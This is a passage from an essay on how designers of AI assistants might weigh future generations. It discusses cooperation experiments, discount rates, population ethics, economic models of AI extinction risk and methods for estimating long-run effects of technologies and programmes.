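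So the idea is a poor target for training, although a designer can still check whether a particular preference survives learning the facts.

### Experiments in speaking for the future

Even if we don't know what future people will value, they will almost certainly need water, food and a tolerable climate. It is often clear how to meet needs like these, and the difficulty is getting people alive now to do it.

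Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) devised a game to study this in *Cooperating with the future*. Five players, representing one generation, shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next five players. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. The game had an 80% chance of continuing after each generation, and players gained nothing by leaving units behind.

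About 68% of players took no more than their fair share of 10, but only 4 of the 18 pools that were due to continue to a second generation survived the first, and none reached the fourth. When the researchers then had each group vote and gave every player the median amount proposed, all 20 pools survived in every generation.

Probability explains much of the difference. Suppose each player takes either 10 or 20, and has a 68% chance of taking 10. Without a vote, all five have to take 10, which happens about 15% of the time ($0.68^5$). With a vote, only three have to, which happens about 81% of the time. Voting also increased the share of players who showed restraint, to 88%, probably because they no longer feared that others would waste their sacrifice. At that rate, a majority for restraint would form about 99% of the time.

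The vote had to bind everyone, because pools rarely lasted when it bound only three of the five players. In simulations based on the players' real decisions, 1.5% of pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound three players, compared with 84% when it bound all five. The problem is much easier in the game than in real life, because players knew exactly how much they could safely take and that the next group would want money. Still, the game shows that a group can protect people who have no vote if enough of its members care about them.

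Researchers in Japan have tried to make people care more about future generations. In an approach called Future Design, some participants represent "imaginary future generations" by speaking as if they were their current age but living decades from now. In the first experiment, reviewed in *Future design* (Saijo, 2025), groups of three chose between a larger payment that reduced what later groups could earn and a smaller one that didn't. The share of groups choosing the smaller payment was 28% without a negotiator for future generations and 60% when one member had that job.

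The same method had no effect in Dhaka, where about 30% of groups made the sustainable choice with or without an imaginary future person. Researchers then asked every player to decide first as a member of the next generation and then as themselves, and the share rose above 80%. In Nepal, the share rose from 64% to 85% when people's reasons for their choices were recorded so that later generations could read them. Saijo founded the approach, so independent replications would be valuable. Participants may also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Saijo does report failures, such as laboratory tests that found no benefit from Demeny voting, which gives parents extra votes on behalf of their children.

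The town of Yahaba tried Future Design in 2015 while drawing up a plan for 2060. According to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, residents formed four groups of five or six, and two of the groups spoke as people of 2060. The other two mostly worried about present problems, such as a shortage of nursing homes. Those speaking as people of 2060 were more inventive and proposed, for example, turning a local mountain into a nature park dedicated to a famous author. In a later session on the water supply, residents proposed raising their own water rates, and the town did so. This decision is better evidence than a vision statement because it cost living people money. But there was no comparable town without the exercise, and Yahaba might have raised its rates anyway.

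Role-playing future people doesn't reveal what they will value. A resident in 2015 who imagines 2060 will usually imagine people who want roughly what she wants, and someone in 1990 playing a person from 2021 would probably have got attitudes to homosexuality badly wrong. Role-play is therefore better suited to planning water pipes than to deciding whether children should have AI friends.

### Laws and commissioners

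Wales has gone furthest in making concern for future people a legal duty. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising future generations' ability to meet theirs. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises these bodies and reviews their work.

After ten years, there is more evidence that the Act has changed how officials talk and plan than that it has changed their decisions. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found mixed progress and little system-wide change. It cites the Auditor General's 2025 conclusion that the Act was influencing long-term planning and daily decisions, although some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration. Few of the nearly 350 citizens who took part in the review knew much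 about the Act. One witness warned of "future-generations washing", in which organisations use the Act's language while carrying on as before.

Several witnesses told the committee that it was hard to establish whether the Act had caused any particular decision. In 2019, for example, the Welsh government cancelled a motorway near Newport that the Commissioner had opposed. Supporters often credit the Act, but the First Minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, and he might have cancelled it without the Act. More recently, *Cymru Can The Long View* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026) reports that all 13 of the country's Public Services Boards, which bring together councils, health boards and other services, are now working on climate risk assessments, compared with only half before the Commissioner's 2025 report. This is encouraging, but the assessments will protect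 people only if somebody acts on them.

The Commissioner's power is also limited. A witness put the office's budget at £1.6 million, to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee wants the next government to consider letting the Commissioner bring legal challenges and having parliament, rather than ministers, appoint and fund the office. Independence from ministers matters because future people can't complain if a government gets rid of their representative. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one term.

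In September 2024, UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations alongside the Pact for the Future. In the declaration, they promise to take future people's needs and interests into account, but it isn't legally binding and doesn't give anyone the power to challenge a government on future people's behalf. Member states plan to review in 2028 how they have carried it out.

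## How much weight future people should get

The governments that adopted the Declaration on Future Generations didn't specify how much weight future people's interests should get. When officials assess a railway or a climate policy, they set this weight with a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce a benefit's value for each year it is delayed. Over a century or two, a small difference in the rate greatly changes how much a benefit counts.

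### The Ramsey rule

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out how much a society should save. Economists now use his result as a formula for the discount rate:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

The growth rate *g* is how much consumption per person rises each year. η (eta) is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With η at 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and with η at 2 it does a quarter as much. So if consumption grows by *g* per cent a year, an extra dollar does about η*g* per cent less good each year. Pure time preference, δ (delta), is the rate at which a society marks down well-being simply because it comes later. Adding δ and η*g* gives the yearly fall in the value of a future dollar, which is the return *r* a dollar must earn to be worth saving.

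The choice of numbers became famous after 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern told the British government that climate change required urgent action. The American economist William Nordhaus favored a more gradual start.

| | δ | η | *g* | *r* | Present value of a $1 billion harm in 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $62 million |
| Figures often given for Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about $22,000 |

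The second row only approximates Nordhaus's position. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives discount rates of 1.4% for Stern and 4.5% for Nordhaus over the long term. At 4.5%, the harm counts as about $150,000, nearly seven times as much as at 5.5% but still a tiny fraction of Stern's figure.

Growth accounts for more of the gap than impatience does. At 2% growth a year, people in 200 years would be about 52 times richer than people today, and with η at 2, an extra dollar would do them less than a two-thousandth as much good. Impatience alone, with δ at 1.5%, would only reduce the harm to about $51 million.

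Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to choose the numbers. Stern argued mainly from ethics, while Nordhaus wanted the rate to match what investments earn. The case for following the market is that a government could invest $150,000 at 4.5% and give the people of 2226 $1 billion to make up for the harm. Spending $1 million to prevent the harm would then waste their money as well as ours. But this works only if somebody sets up the fund and every later government leaves it alone. It also assumes that money can make up for the harm, which is doubtful if the harm is that a generation never learned to make friends.

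### What experts and governments recommend

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues asked economists who had published on discounting what rate to use for projects with effects on later generations. The median answer was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the economists were comfortable with that rate, though answers ranged from 0 to 10%. They agreed less about the rate of impatience, δ. The most common value was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the highest was 8%.

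Most of the economists hadn't simply applied the Ramsey rule. Putting each economist's own values into it gave a median discount rate of 3%. Some wanted a lower rate because growth is uncertain, and money set aside for the future will do the most good if the future turns out poor. Others pointed out that nature may become scarcer, so a richer society with fewer forests would value each forest more.

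Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, put the same questions to philosophers. The philosophers' average recommendation matched the economists' 2.27%, even though 64% of the philosophers chose zero for δ, compared with 25% of the economists. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, 91% of the philosophers were comfortable with 2%, but that must be ten people out of eleven, since Nesje and colleagues say all but one of the philosophers supported 2%. Only 29 philosophers replied, and almost half of those didn't name a rate. Many also objected to reducing the question to a formula.

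Governments have used widely different discount rates. Nesje and colleagues cite calculations by the first Trump administration in which raising the rate from 3% to 7% cut the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide by a factor of seven.

Britain's standard discount rate is 3.5%, which combines 0.5% for impatience, 2% for growth (with η at 1) and 1% for catastrophic risk. HM Treasury lowers the rate to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommends 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% after that. A benefit of £1 million in 100 years is worth about £51,000 today under the existing rates and would be worth about £78,000 under the proposed ones. The radio station WDEZ reports that the Treasury will cut the main rate to 3% and publish the details with the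 budget on 28 October.

Freeman and Groom advise officials to analyse people's welfare directly, instead of relying on a standard discount rate, for effects more than 125 years away and for "transformational" projects. These projects may change the growth rate of the whole economy, which is one of the numbers in the formula, and advanced AI could plausibly do that. Freeman and Groom also want officials to report the undiscounted benefits of projects that affect later generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

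### Impatience, wealth and extinction

The discount rate combines reasons that have little to do with each other, and someone can accept one of them and reject the rest.

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later people less weight because of when they live. Parfit agreed, and imagined someone leaving broken glass in a wood. If a child cuts her foot on it in a hundred years, the injury is as bad as if it happened tomorrow, even though she hasn't been born yet. He also noted that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years.

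People do have special ties to those close to them, though. One philosopher in the survey by Nesje and colleagues thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to "those nearer and dearer to us". Parfit accepted part of this, but special ties don't support a constant yearly discount rate. A man may care more about his children than his great-grandchildren, but he has no closer tie to the people of 2326 than to those of 2426. Yet a discount rate of 1.5% a year gives the people of 2326 more than four times as much weight. A company's duties to its users don't entitle it to harm later generations, just as they don't entitle it to harm strangers.

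Setting δ at zero has an awkward consequence too. If thousands of later generations count fully, people today might have to live in poverty to make all of them slightly richer. A higher η makes this less likely, since later people will probably be rich already. There may also be a limit to how much any generation has to sacrifice, just as most people think there is a limit to how much anyone has to give to charity. Accepting such a limit seems better than pretending later people's suffering matters less.

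Discounting because later people will be richer follows the same reasoning that favours poor people over rich ones today, and doesn't depend on time as such. If later people are poorer, this reasoning gives harms to them more weight than harms to people today. For example, if consumption shrinks by 1% a year, Stern's values for δ and η give a discount rate of −0.9%, and a $1 billion harm in 200 years counts as about $6 billion today.

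Discounting for growth also applies to money rather than directly to well-being, because an extra dollar does less for a rich woman, but loneliness may hurt her just as much. British officials discount health at only 1.5% because they leave out the growth term. Freeman and Groom would abolish this separate rate, but if officials also raised the money value of health by 2% a year, the results would be almost the same. If a designer discounts well-being only by δ, a loss of 1,000 WELLBYs a century from now counts as about 905 with Stern's value for δ and about 226 with the 1.5% usually attributed to Nordhaus.

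Finally, a benefit in 2226 is worth nothing if nobody is alive to receive it. Stern set δ slightly above zero for this reason. Even a 0.1% yearly risk adds up to almost a 10% chance of extinction within a century. The British Treasury's 1% for catastrophic risk would imply a 63% chance if it covered only extinction, but it also covers individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. Freeman and Groom keep the 1% but justify it on the grounds that most projects tend to bring the least benefit when society is poorest.

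Assuming a fixed extinction risk is reasonable when evaluating a railway, which won't change that risk, but it makes no sense when evaluating a technology that might cause or prevent extinction.

### When a decision changes who is born

Decisions made now will almost certainly change which people exist in 2226, although the calculations so far assume they won't. If a couple conceive a month later, they have a different child. If a chatbot keeps the man in the new city at home on the evening when he would have met his future wife, none of their descendants will ever exist. Two designs for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could lead to completely different populations within a few generations.

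Parfit's non-identity problem concerns whether a policy can harm people who would not have existed without it. Suppose a country uses up its natural resources, which makes people slightly richer for 200 years and much poorer afterwards. The people alive in 300 years are poor, but their lives are still worth living, and under a more careful policy they would never have been born. If harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the policy hasn't harmed them.

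Hardly anyone concludes that this makes the policy acceptable. Some philosophers reply that we can harm people by bringing them into existence in a bad condition, and that this harm doesn't depend on a comparison with any alternative. This works for lives full of pain, but less well for people who are glad to be alive. Parfit thought it made no moral difference whether the worse-off people were the same ones who would otherwise have lived. That seems right, but it means we have to compare whole populations as well as ask how a decision changes each person's life.

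The total view ranks populations by the sum of everyone's well-being. On a scale where zero is a life on the border of being worth living, ten billion people at level 8 have a total of 80 billion, while a trillion people at level 0.1 have a total of 100 billion. The total view therefore ranks the trillion lives higher, even though each is barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

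The average view, which ranks outcomes by well-being per person, avoids it but has a worse problem. If everyone is in torment at a well-being of −10, adding people at −9 raises the average, so creating more tormented people counts as an improvement.

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself. This explains why few people feel obliged to have as many happy children as possible. But it is hard to condemn the country that used up its resources on these views. It is also hard to make them consistent. Suppose a couple can have no child, a daughter whose life goes at level 5, or the same daughter at level 7. If having her at either level is exactly as good as having no child, then both levels are equally good, even though 7 is better for her.

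Rejecting the total view isn't enough to escape the repugnant conclusion. Suppose there are ten billion people at level 8, and ten billion others are added at level 1 without affecting the first group. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the new people's lives are worth living. Moving everyone to level 5 would then improve the total, the average and equality, so twenty billion people at 5 should be better than ten billion at 8. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

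The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that the difficulty is general. In one version of his result, no ranking of populations can meet all of these conditions, which I state here only roughly:

- If everyone in one population is equally well off, and better off than anyone in another population of the same size, the first population is better.
- Raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones can justify a slight loss to one other person.
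- Raising enough badly off people almost to the level of someone at the top can justify a slight loss to that person.
- Adding some number of terrible lives is no better than adding any number of lives worth living.
- Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

As with Arrow's theorem, anyone who wants a complete ranking has to give something up. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists argued that a theory can't be ruled out just because it implies the repugnant conclusion.

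Designers can often avoid the dispute between the total and average views, because the two agree whenever the options lead to populations of the same size, even if the people are different. The views can disagree sharply about extinction, because it changes how many people ever live.

### Trading extinction risk for growth

The economist Charles Jones examined that choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, a planner decides how many years, *T*, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10% and carries about a 1% risk of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figure for illustration. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and any survivors keep the same consumption for ever. The planner maximises

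$$e^{-hT} \times \frac{N}{\rho} \times u\left(c_0e^{gT}\right)$$

where *h* is the yearly extinction risk, *N* the number of people, ρ the discount rate on well-being and $c_0$ today's consumption. Changing *N* or ρ changes the total but not the best *T*. In this version, caring more about the future makes no difference, because future people share equally in the growth and the risk.

The planner's choice depends heavily on *u*, the well-being a person gets from consumption *c*:

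$$u(c) = \begin{cases} \bar{u} + \ln c & \text{if } \eta = 1 \\ \bar{u} + \dfrac{c^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here η means the same as in the Ramsey rule, death counts as zero, and the constant $\bar{u}$ makes being alive better than being dead. When η is 1 (log utility), well-being rises without limit as people get richer, but more and more slowly. When η is above 1, well-being can never exceed $\bar{u}$, no matter how much people consume.

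The planner keeps the AI running until a year of life is worth *g*/*h* years of consumption, which is 10 here. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption of about $40,000. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra money. With log utility, it is $6 + \ln c$ once consumption is *c* times today's level, so it reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. With η at 2, it is $7c - 1$ and reaches 10 when consumption has risen 57%.

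| η | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Extinction risk accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, *g*/*h* is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner doesn't switch the AI on for any value of η in the table.

In a richer model, the planner faces a single extinction risk at the start. If humanity survives, either growth rises permanently from 2% to 10%, or consumption immediately becomes infinite. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept.

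| What survivors get | η = 1.01 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and longer lives | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and longer lives | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| Infinite consumption, with less discounting | 91.0% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Infinite consumption and longer lives, with less discounting | 99.2% | 91.2% | 91.0% |

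With η at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because well-being has an upper limit. Longer lives justify much more risk, since an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does.

Surprisingly, the planner in the last row cares more about the future but is less careful about extinction. This is because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner adds up everyone's well-being. Jones gets a similar result without a permanently growing population. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, a planner who doesn't discount would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. These results follow from the total view, so the objections to that view are reasons to distrust them.

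Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a 10% risk of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Parfit would have disagreed. He thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because survivors could rebuild civilisation. Jones also leaves out the option of delaying AI while researchers make it safer. Either consideration could make the planner more cautious.

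### Spending to reduce the risk

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that people will develop AI anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that a person would pay about $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death.

In his main example, AI carries a 1% extinction risk over ten years, and safety spending could remove at most half of it. Spending one year's entire GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade, even if future generations get no weight. Giving weight to as many future people as are alive now raises the figure to 29.5%.

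Nobody knows how well spending to reduce AI's existential risk would work. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" but points to huge uncertainty about its parameters. Jones tried to allow for this uncertainty by running ten million simulations with different parameter values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

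Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on a prominent argument from the interests of future people, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the living.

People who disagree about how much future generations matter can still agree to spend more on preventing extinction, because extinction would kill them too. They have less reason to agree about a slow decline in friendship that mostly affects people born after 2100, because the importance of that harm depends heavily on how much weight future people get.

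### Using estimates far outside their range

Economists estimate η partly from ordinary behaviour, such as how people save or how much risk they take with their income. Those choices seldom involve the prospect of becoming 55 times richer, and for small changes, different values of η are hard to tell apart. On a scale where a 1% rise in consumption adds about 0.01 to well-being, a 20% rise adds 0.18 with η at 1 and 0.17 with η at 2. A 55-fold rise adds about 4 with η at 1 and less than 1 with η at 2.

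Jones finds it unappealing that with η at 1 or below, a planner would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty for infinite consumption. He regards this as consistent with economists' usual focus on values above 1. That is reasonable, but anyone who chooses a value of η because it gives an acceptable answer about extinction can't use the model as independent evidence for that answer.

Log utility sets η at 1, which was the median answer in the survey of economists by Drupp and colleagues. Freeman and Groom consider 1 to 1.5 plausible for Britain. With growth of 1.5%, raising η from 1 to 1.5 reduces the present value of a benefit in 30 years by about a fifth. In Jones's simplest model, the same change reduces the acceptable extinction risk from 33% to about 8%. Freeman and Groom's recommended value, 1.25, gives about 13%.

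Estimates of the value of a life have a similar weakness. Economists base them largely on the extra pay workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death might refuse $3.3 million for a one-in-three risk, although both imply a life worth $10 million. Market interest rates also have limits. Freeman and Groom use British bond yields that extend only 40 years ahead, and they warn that errors in the discount rate compound over longer periods.

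A planner can still use these models by checking which conclusions hold for all plausible values. In Jones's simplest model, if the yearly extinction risk is 2%, the planner should not run the AI at all for any η of 1 or more. If the risk is 1%, the planner might run it for anywhere from two years to forty, depending on η.

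## Evidence on effects that last for decades

Designers have to find out how their decisions would affect future people, however much weight they give those people. The trials of AI companions and assistants lasted only weeks, and ChatGPT is less than four years old, so evidence about effects that last for decades has to come from older technologies and programmes, or from predictions.

### When a technology reaches some places first

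Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other American colleges in batches before opening to everyone in September 2006. Students needed an email address from an admitted college, so for a few semesters some colleges had Facebook and others didn't. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 answers to a student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008.

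The researchers compared changes in an index of poor mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same months at colleges that were still waiting for it. A direct comparison of colleges with and without Facebook would have been misleading, because selective colleges got it earlier and their students already had worse mental health. The researchers' method, called difference-in-differences, relies on the same assumption as the before-and-after surveys in IEEE 7010, that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

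The index rose by 0.085 SD more at the colleges with Facebook. That is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, or enough to raise the number of students with depression from 25 in every hundred to roughly 27. The effect grew with exposure over the two and a half years that the researchers could observe. It was larger for students who might feel left out, such as those living off campus. The researchers think the effect arose most likely because Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

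The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so the estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who never joined but lived among people who had. The trial that paid people to leave Facebook for a month couldn't measure this college-wide effect, because everyone around them stayed. The study has weaknesses too. On average, only 37% of the students approached answered the survey, and the Facebook of 2005 lacked many later features. Mental health might also have already been changing differently across the colleges, though Braghieri and colleagues checked for this in several ways, including by comparing students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time.

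Once every college has Facebook, researchers have no colleges without it for comparison. To study longer-term effects, they can compare people whom a technology reached at different ages. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro did this for television in 2008. The Second World War and a freeze on new licences had delayed stations in some American cities, so children born in the same year could have had access to television for very different lengths of time before they started school. Using tests that pupils took in 1965, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that each extra year of television before school raised scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, and they could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03. This is reassuring about television's effect on learning, at least for the programmes of the 1950s, but it isn't evidence about its effect on friendships.

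In 1973, television reached a Canadian town that had been unable to receive it. Researchers called the town Notel and compared it with two similar towns that already had television. Two years later, people in Notel took part in fewer community activities than before, and children were more aggressive in the playground. The designer of a warm AI assistant would want to know about social effects like these, but Notel could have changed for many reasons other than television.

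It is too late to study the arrival of AI assistants this way, but a company could still launch a new companion feature in randomly chosen cities first and survey people there whether or not they used it. It would have to withhold the feature from the other cities for long enough to learn something, which might hurt its business.

### Trials that followed children into adulthood

The best evidence about effects over decades comes from randomised trials whose researchers kept in touch with the participants. Between 1962 and 1967, the Perry Preschool programme in Ypsilanti, Michigan, enrolled 123 poor Black children and gave about half of them weekday-morning preschool and weekly home visits. The preschool group's IQ scores rose at first, but within a few years they were almost no higher than the comparison group's. Anyone judging the programme by IQ when the children were ten would probably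 have called it a failure.

By age 40, the preschool group had median earnings of about $20,800 a year, compared with $15,300 for the others. They had also been arrested less often, with 36% arrested at least five times, compared with 55% of the others. Researchers usually attribute these differences to lasting changes in motivation or self-control, which IQ tests don't measure. The evidence is fragile because the study had so few children and staff moved some of them between groups after the random draw. Early gains that fade also don't always return. In a trial of nearly 3,000 children, those who won places in Tennessee's state preschools were ahead at first, but by sixth grade they had lower test scores than the children who hadn't won places.

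Researchers in a much larger Kenyan trial phased in deworming pills across 75 primary schools with 32,565 pupils, so that children in some schools got two or three more years of treatment than children in others. At first, treated pupils missed less school, and so did children up to 6 kilometres away, presumably because there were fewer worms to catch. But *The Contribution of Community Health Education to Sustainable Control* points out that the researchers found no evidence of better test scores.

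*The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* reports that ten years after treatment, women who had been dewormed for longer as girls were 25% more likely to have attended secondary school, and men who had been dewormed for longer as boys worked 17% more hours. Children who had been infants in the same communities, too young for the pills, also scored 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests. A follow-up published in 2021 found that after twenty years, people who had received more treatment spent about 14% more and earned about 13% more an hour, though the margins of error were wide.

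Some researchers doubt that deworming whole schools does this much good. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) describes a long dispute over reviews that pooled many trials and found no average effect on nutrition or education. The two sides now estimate almost the same effect on children's weight, a gain of 0.11 kg (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.24) in one review and 0.13 kg (0.03 to 0.24) in the other. It is harder to explain how such a small change in health could raise earnings by 13% twenty years later. Part of the explanation may be that worms were unusually common in the Kenyan district, and part may be chance.

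In the 1910s, a campaign funded by the Rockefeller family treated hookworm across the American South. *Deworming and Development* describes a study that compared areas with more and less hookworm before and after the campaign, and concluded that persistent childhood infection reduced adult income by 40%. The study did not require a twenty-year trial, but anything else that improved the worst-infected areas at the same time would have inflated the estimate.

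Designers can learn from these trials that an early measure may miss a later benefit or harm. But a result that takes twenty years is still useful for deworming because a pill from 1998 is much the same as one from 2026, whereas an AI assistant would have changed too much by then for the result to be useful.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Researchers can try to shorten the wait with a surrogate index, a method developed by the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang. It uses two sets of data. One is a trial that measured early outcomes *S*, such as mood and time with friends after a month, but ended before anyone could observe the late outcome *Y*. The other is an older study that followed people for long enough to record both. From the older study, the researchers work out the late outcome to expect for someone with particular early outcomes and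 background traits *X*:

$$\mu(S, X) = E[Y \mid S, X]$$

They then apply this formula to everyone in the trial. The estimated long-run effect is the average prediction for the treated group minus the average prediction for the comparison group.

Athey and her colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme. Using employment data from the first year and a half, they could predict the programme's average effect over nine years quite accurately. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that the method also worked for discounts offered to Boston Globe subscribers. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on the newspaper's actual revenue over 18 months. But using early revenue itself to choose who got discounts was not detectably better than the newspaper's existing practice.

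Many technology companies use a cruder method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the simplest version, an "autosurrogate", which uses the short-run effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on that measure. The short-run effect may be measured over only seven days.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions for the full method to work. The trial must have assigned people fairly. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early outcomes the researchers measured. The link between early and late outcomes must be the same in the trial as in the older study.

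An AI product could easily violate the last two conditions. Suppose a company tests a companion on lonely adults for a month, measuring loneliness from 0 to 10. An older study that followed people from 2006 to 2016 gives this formula:

$$\text{loneliness after ten years} = 2 + 0.5 \times \text{loneliness now} - 0.1 \times \text{weekly hours with friends}$$

At the end of the month, people without the companion score 6 for loneliness and see friends for five hours a week. The formula predicts that their loneliness score will be 4.5 in ten years. People with the companion score 5 and see friends just as much, so the formula predicts 4.0 for them. The company announces a lasting benefit of half a point.

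But suppose years of talking to something endlessly patient also make people less willing to tolerate their friends' faults. Nobody measured this effect in the first month, when it had hardly begun. If it eventually adds 0.8 to loneliness, users end up at 4.8, 0.3 worse than if they had never used the product.

The link between relief now and loneliness later may change too. In 2006, someone who became less lonely had usually found company, and that company might well still be there in 2016. The companion's users feel less lonely because of an app. If a point of relief from an app reduces later loneliness by only 0.1 instead of 0.5, the companion leaves people 0.7 worse off. Measuring more things in the first month would help with the lost patience, if somebody thought to measure it, but no measurement in the trial could show that the old formula no longer applied.

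Hidden traits can also bias the estimates. A cheerful temperament might keep someone from being lonely in both 2006 and 2016, and the formula would then attribute some of temperament's effect to early loneliness. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this bias exaggerates long-run effects and can even get their direction wrong. For example, a change that increases short-term engagement might appear to help keep users when it actually reduces the number who stay. Both this paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* propose corrections, which require further assumptions.

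The Perry and Kenyan trials also raise a problem for surrogate indexes. An index built on children's IQ at ten in the Perry trial, or on test scores in the Kenyan one, would have predicted almost no benefit. Longer predictions also require older data. To predict outcomes thirty years ahead, researchers need a study that began at least thirty years ago, and applying it to AI means assuming that people's lives still unfold as they did before the internet was common. A surrogate index seems worth using to predict outcomes a year or two ahead, with as many early measures as a company can collect, but it seems hard to trust for much longer.

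### Effects across centuries

Economists have also looked for effects of decisions made hundreds of years ago. From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the mita, Spain made more than 200 indigenous communities in the Andes send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Communities outside the mita's boundary sent nobody. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compares districts along a stretch of that boundary where the two sides had similar altitudes and ethnic make-up, and had paid similar taxes before the mita began.

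In a 2001 survey, households in the former mita districts consumed about 25% less, and stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among their children. Dell suggests these districts are worse off because they lacked large estates, which Spanish officials had kept out to avoid competition for workers. Elsewhere, estate owners with secure land and political connections lobbied for roads that small farmers still use. Many economists had blamed large estates for Latin America's poverty, so even someone who foresaw in 1573 where the estates would be might have predicted the opposite effect.

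The economist Morgan Kelly has argued since 2019 that much of this research is less secure than it looks. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so fifty villages in one valley may provide little more information than one. A statistical test that treats them as fifty separate pieces of evidence will greatly overstate the certainty of the result. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show this with simulations of 250 imaginary towns and two unrelated variables that vary across the map. Without a correction for location, 38% of the simulations passed a threshold that unrelated data should pass only about 5% of the time.

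They then reran a leading result from each of 30 published studies with better corrections, and only two results were still statistically significant at the 5% level. For Dell's study, the p-value rose from 0.001 to 0.19, so a link at least that strong would turn up about a fifth of the time if the mita had no effect.

That doesn't show that the mita had no lasting effect, and Conley and Kelly insist that they are not disproving any single study. The regression they reran has 1,477 observations, so it is presumably the one on household consumption. Dell had already warned that the household survey was too small to support very flexible models, and she considered her evidence on children's heights, from a much larger census, more robust. The heights may still be good evidence of an effect, but the 25% figure deserves less confidence than it usually gets.

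Even if all of these studies were flawless, a designer couldn't learn from them how often decisions have effects that last for centuries. Researchers choose cases where they suspect a lasting effect, and journal editors have little interest in studies that find none.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

If past data can't settle the matter, a designer could ask people to forecast. Few researchers have tested forecasts over decades, because few are willing to wait that long for results. The psychologist Philip Tetlock already had some old forecasts, which he, Karvetski and colleagues scored in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). Thirteen people had made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997, for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also judged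 which borders would change.
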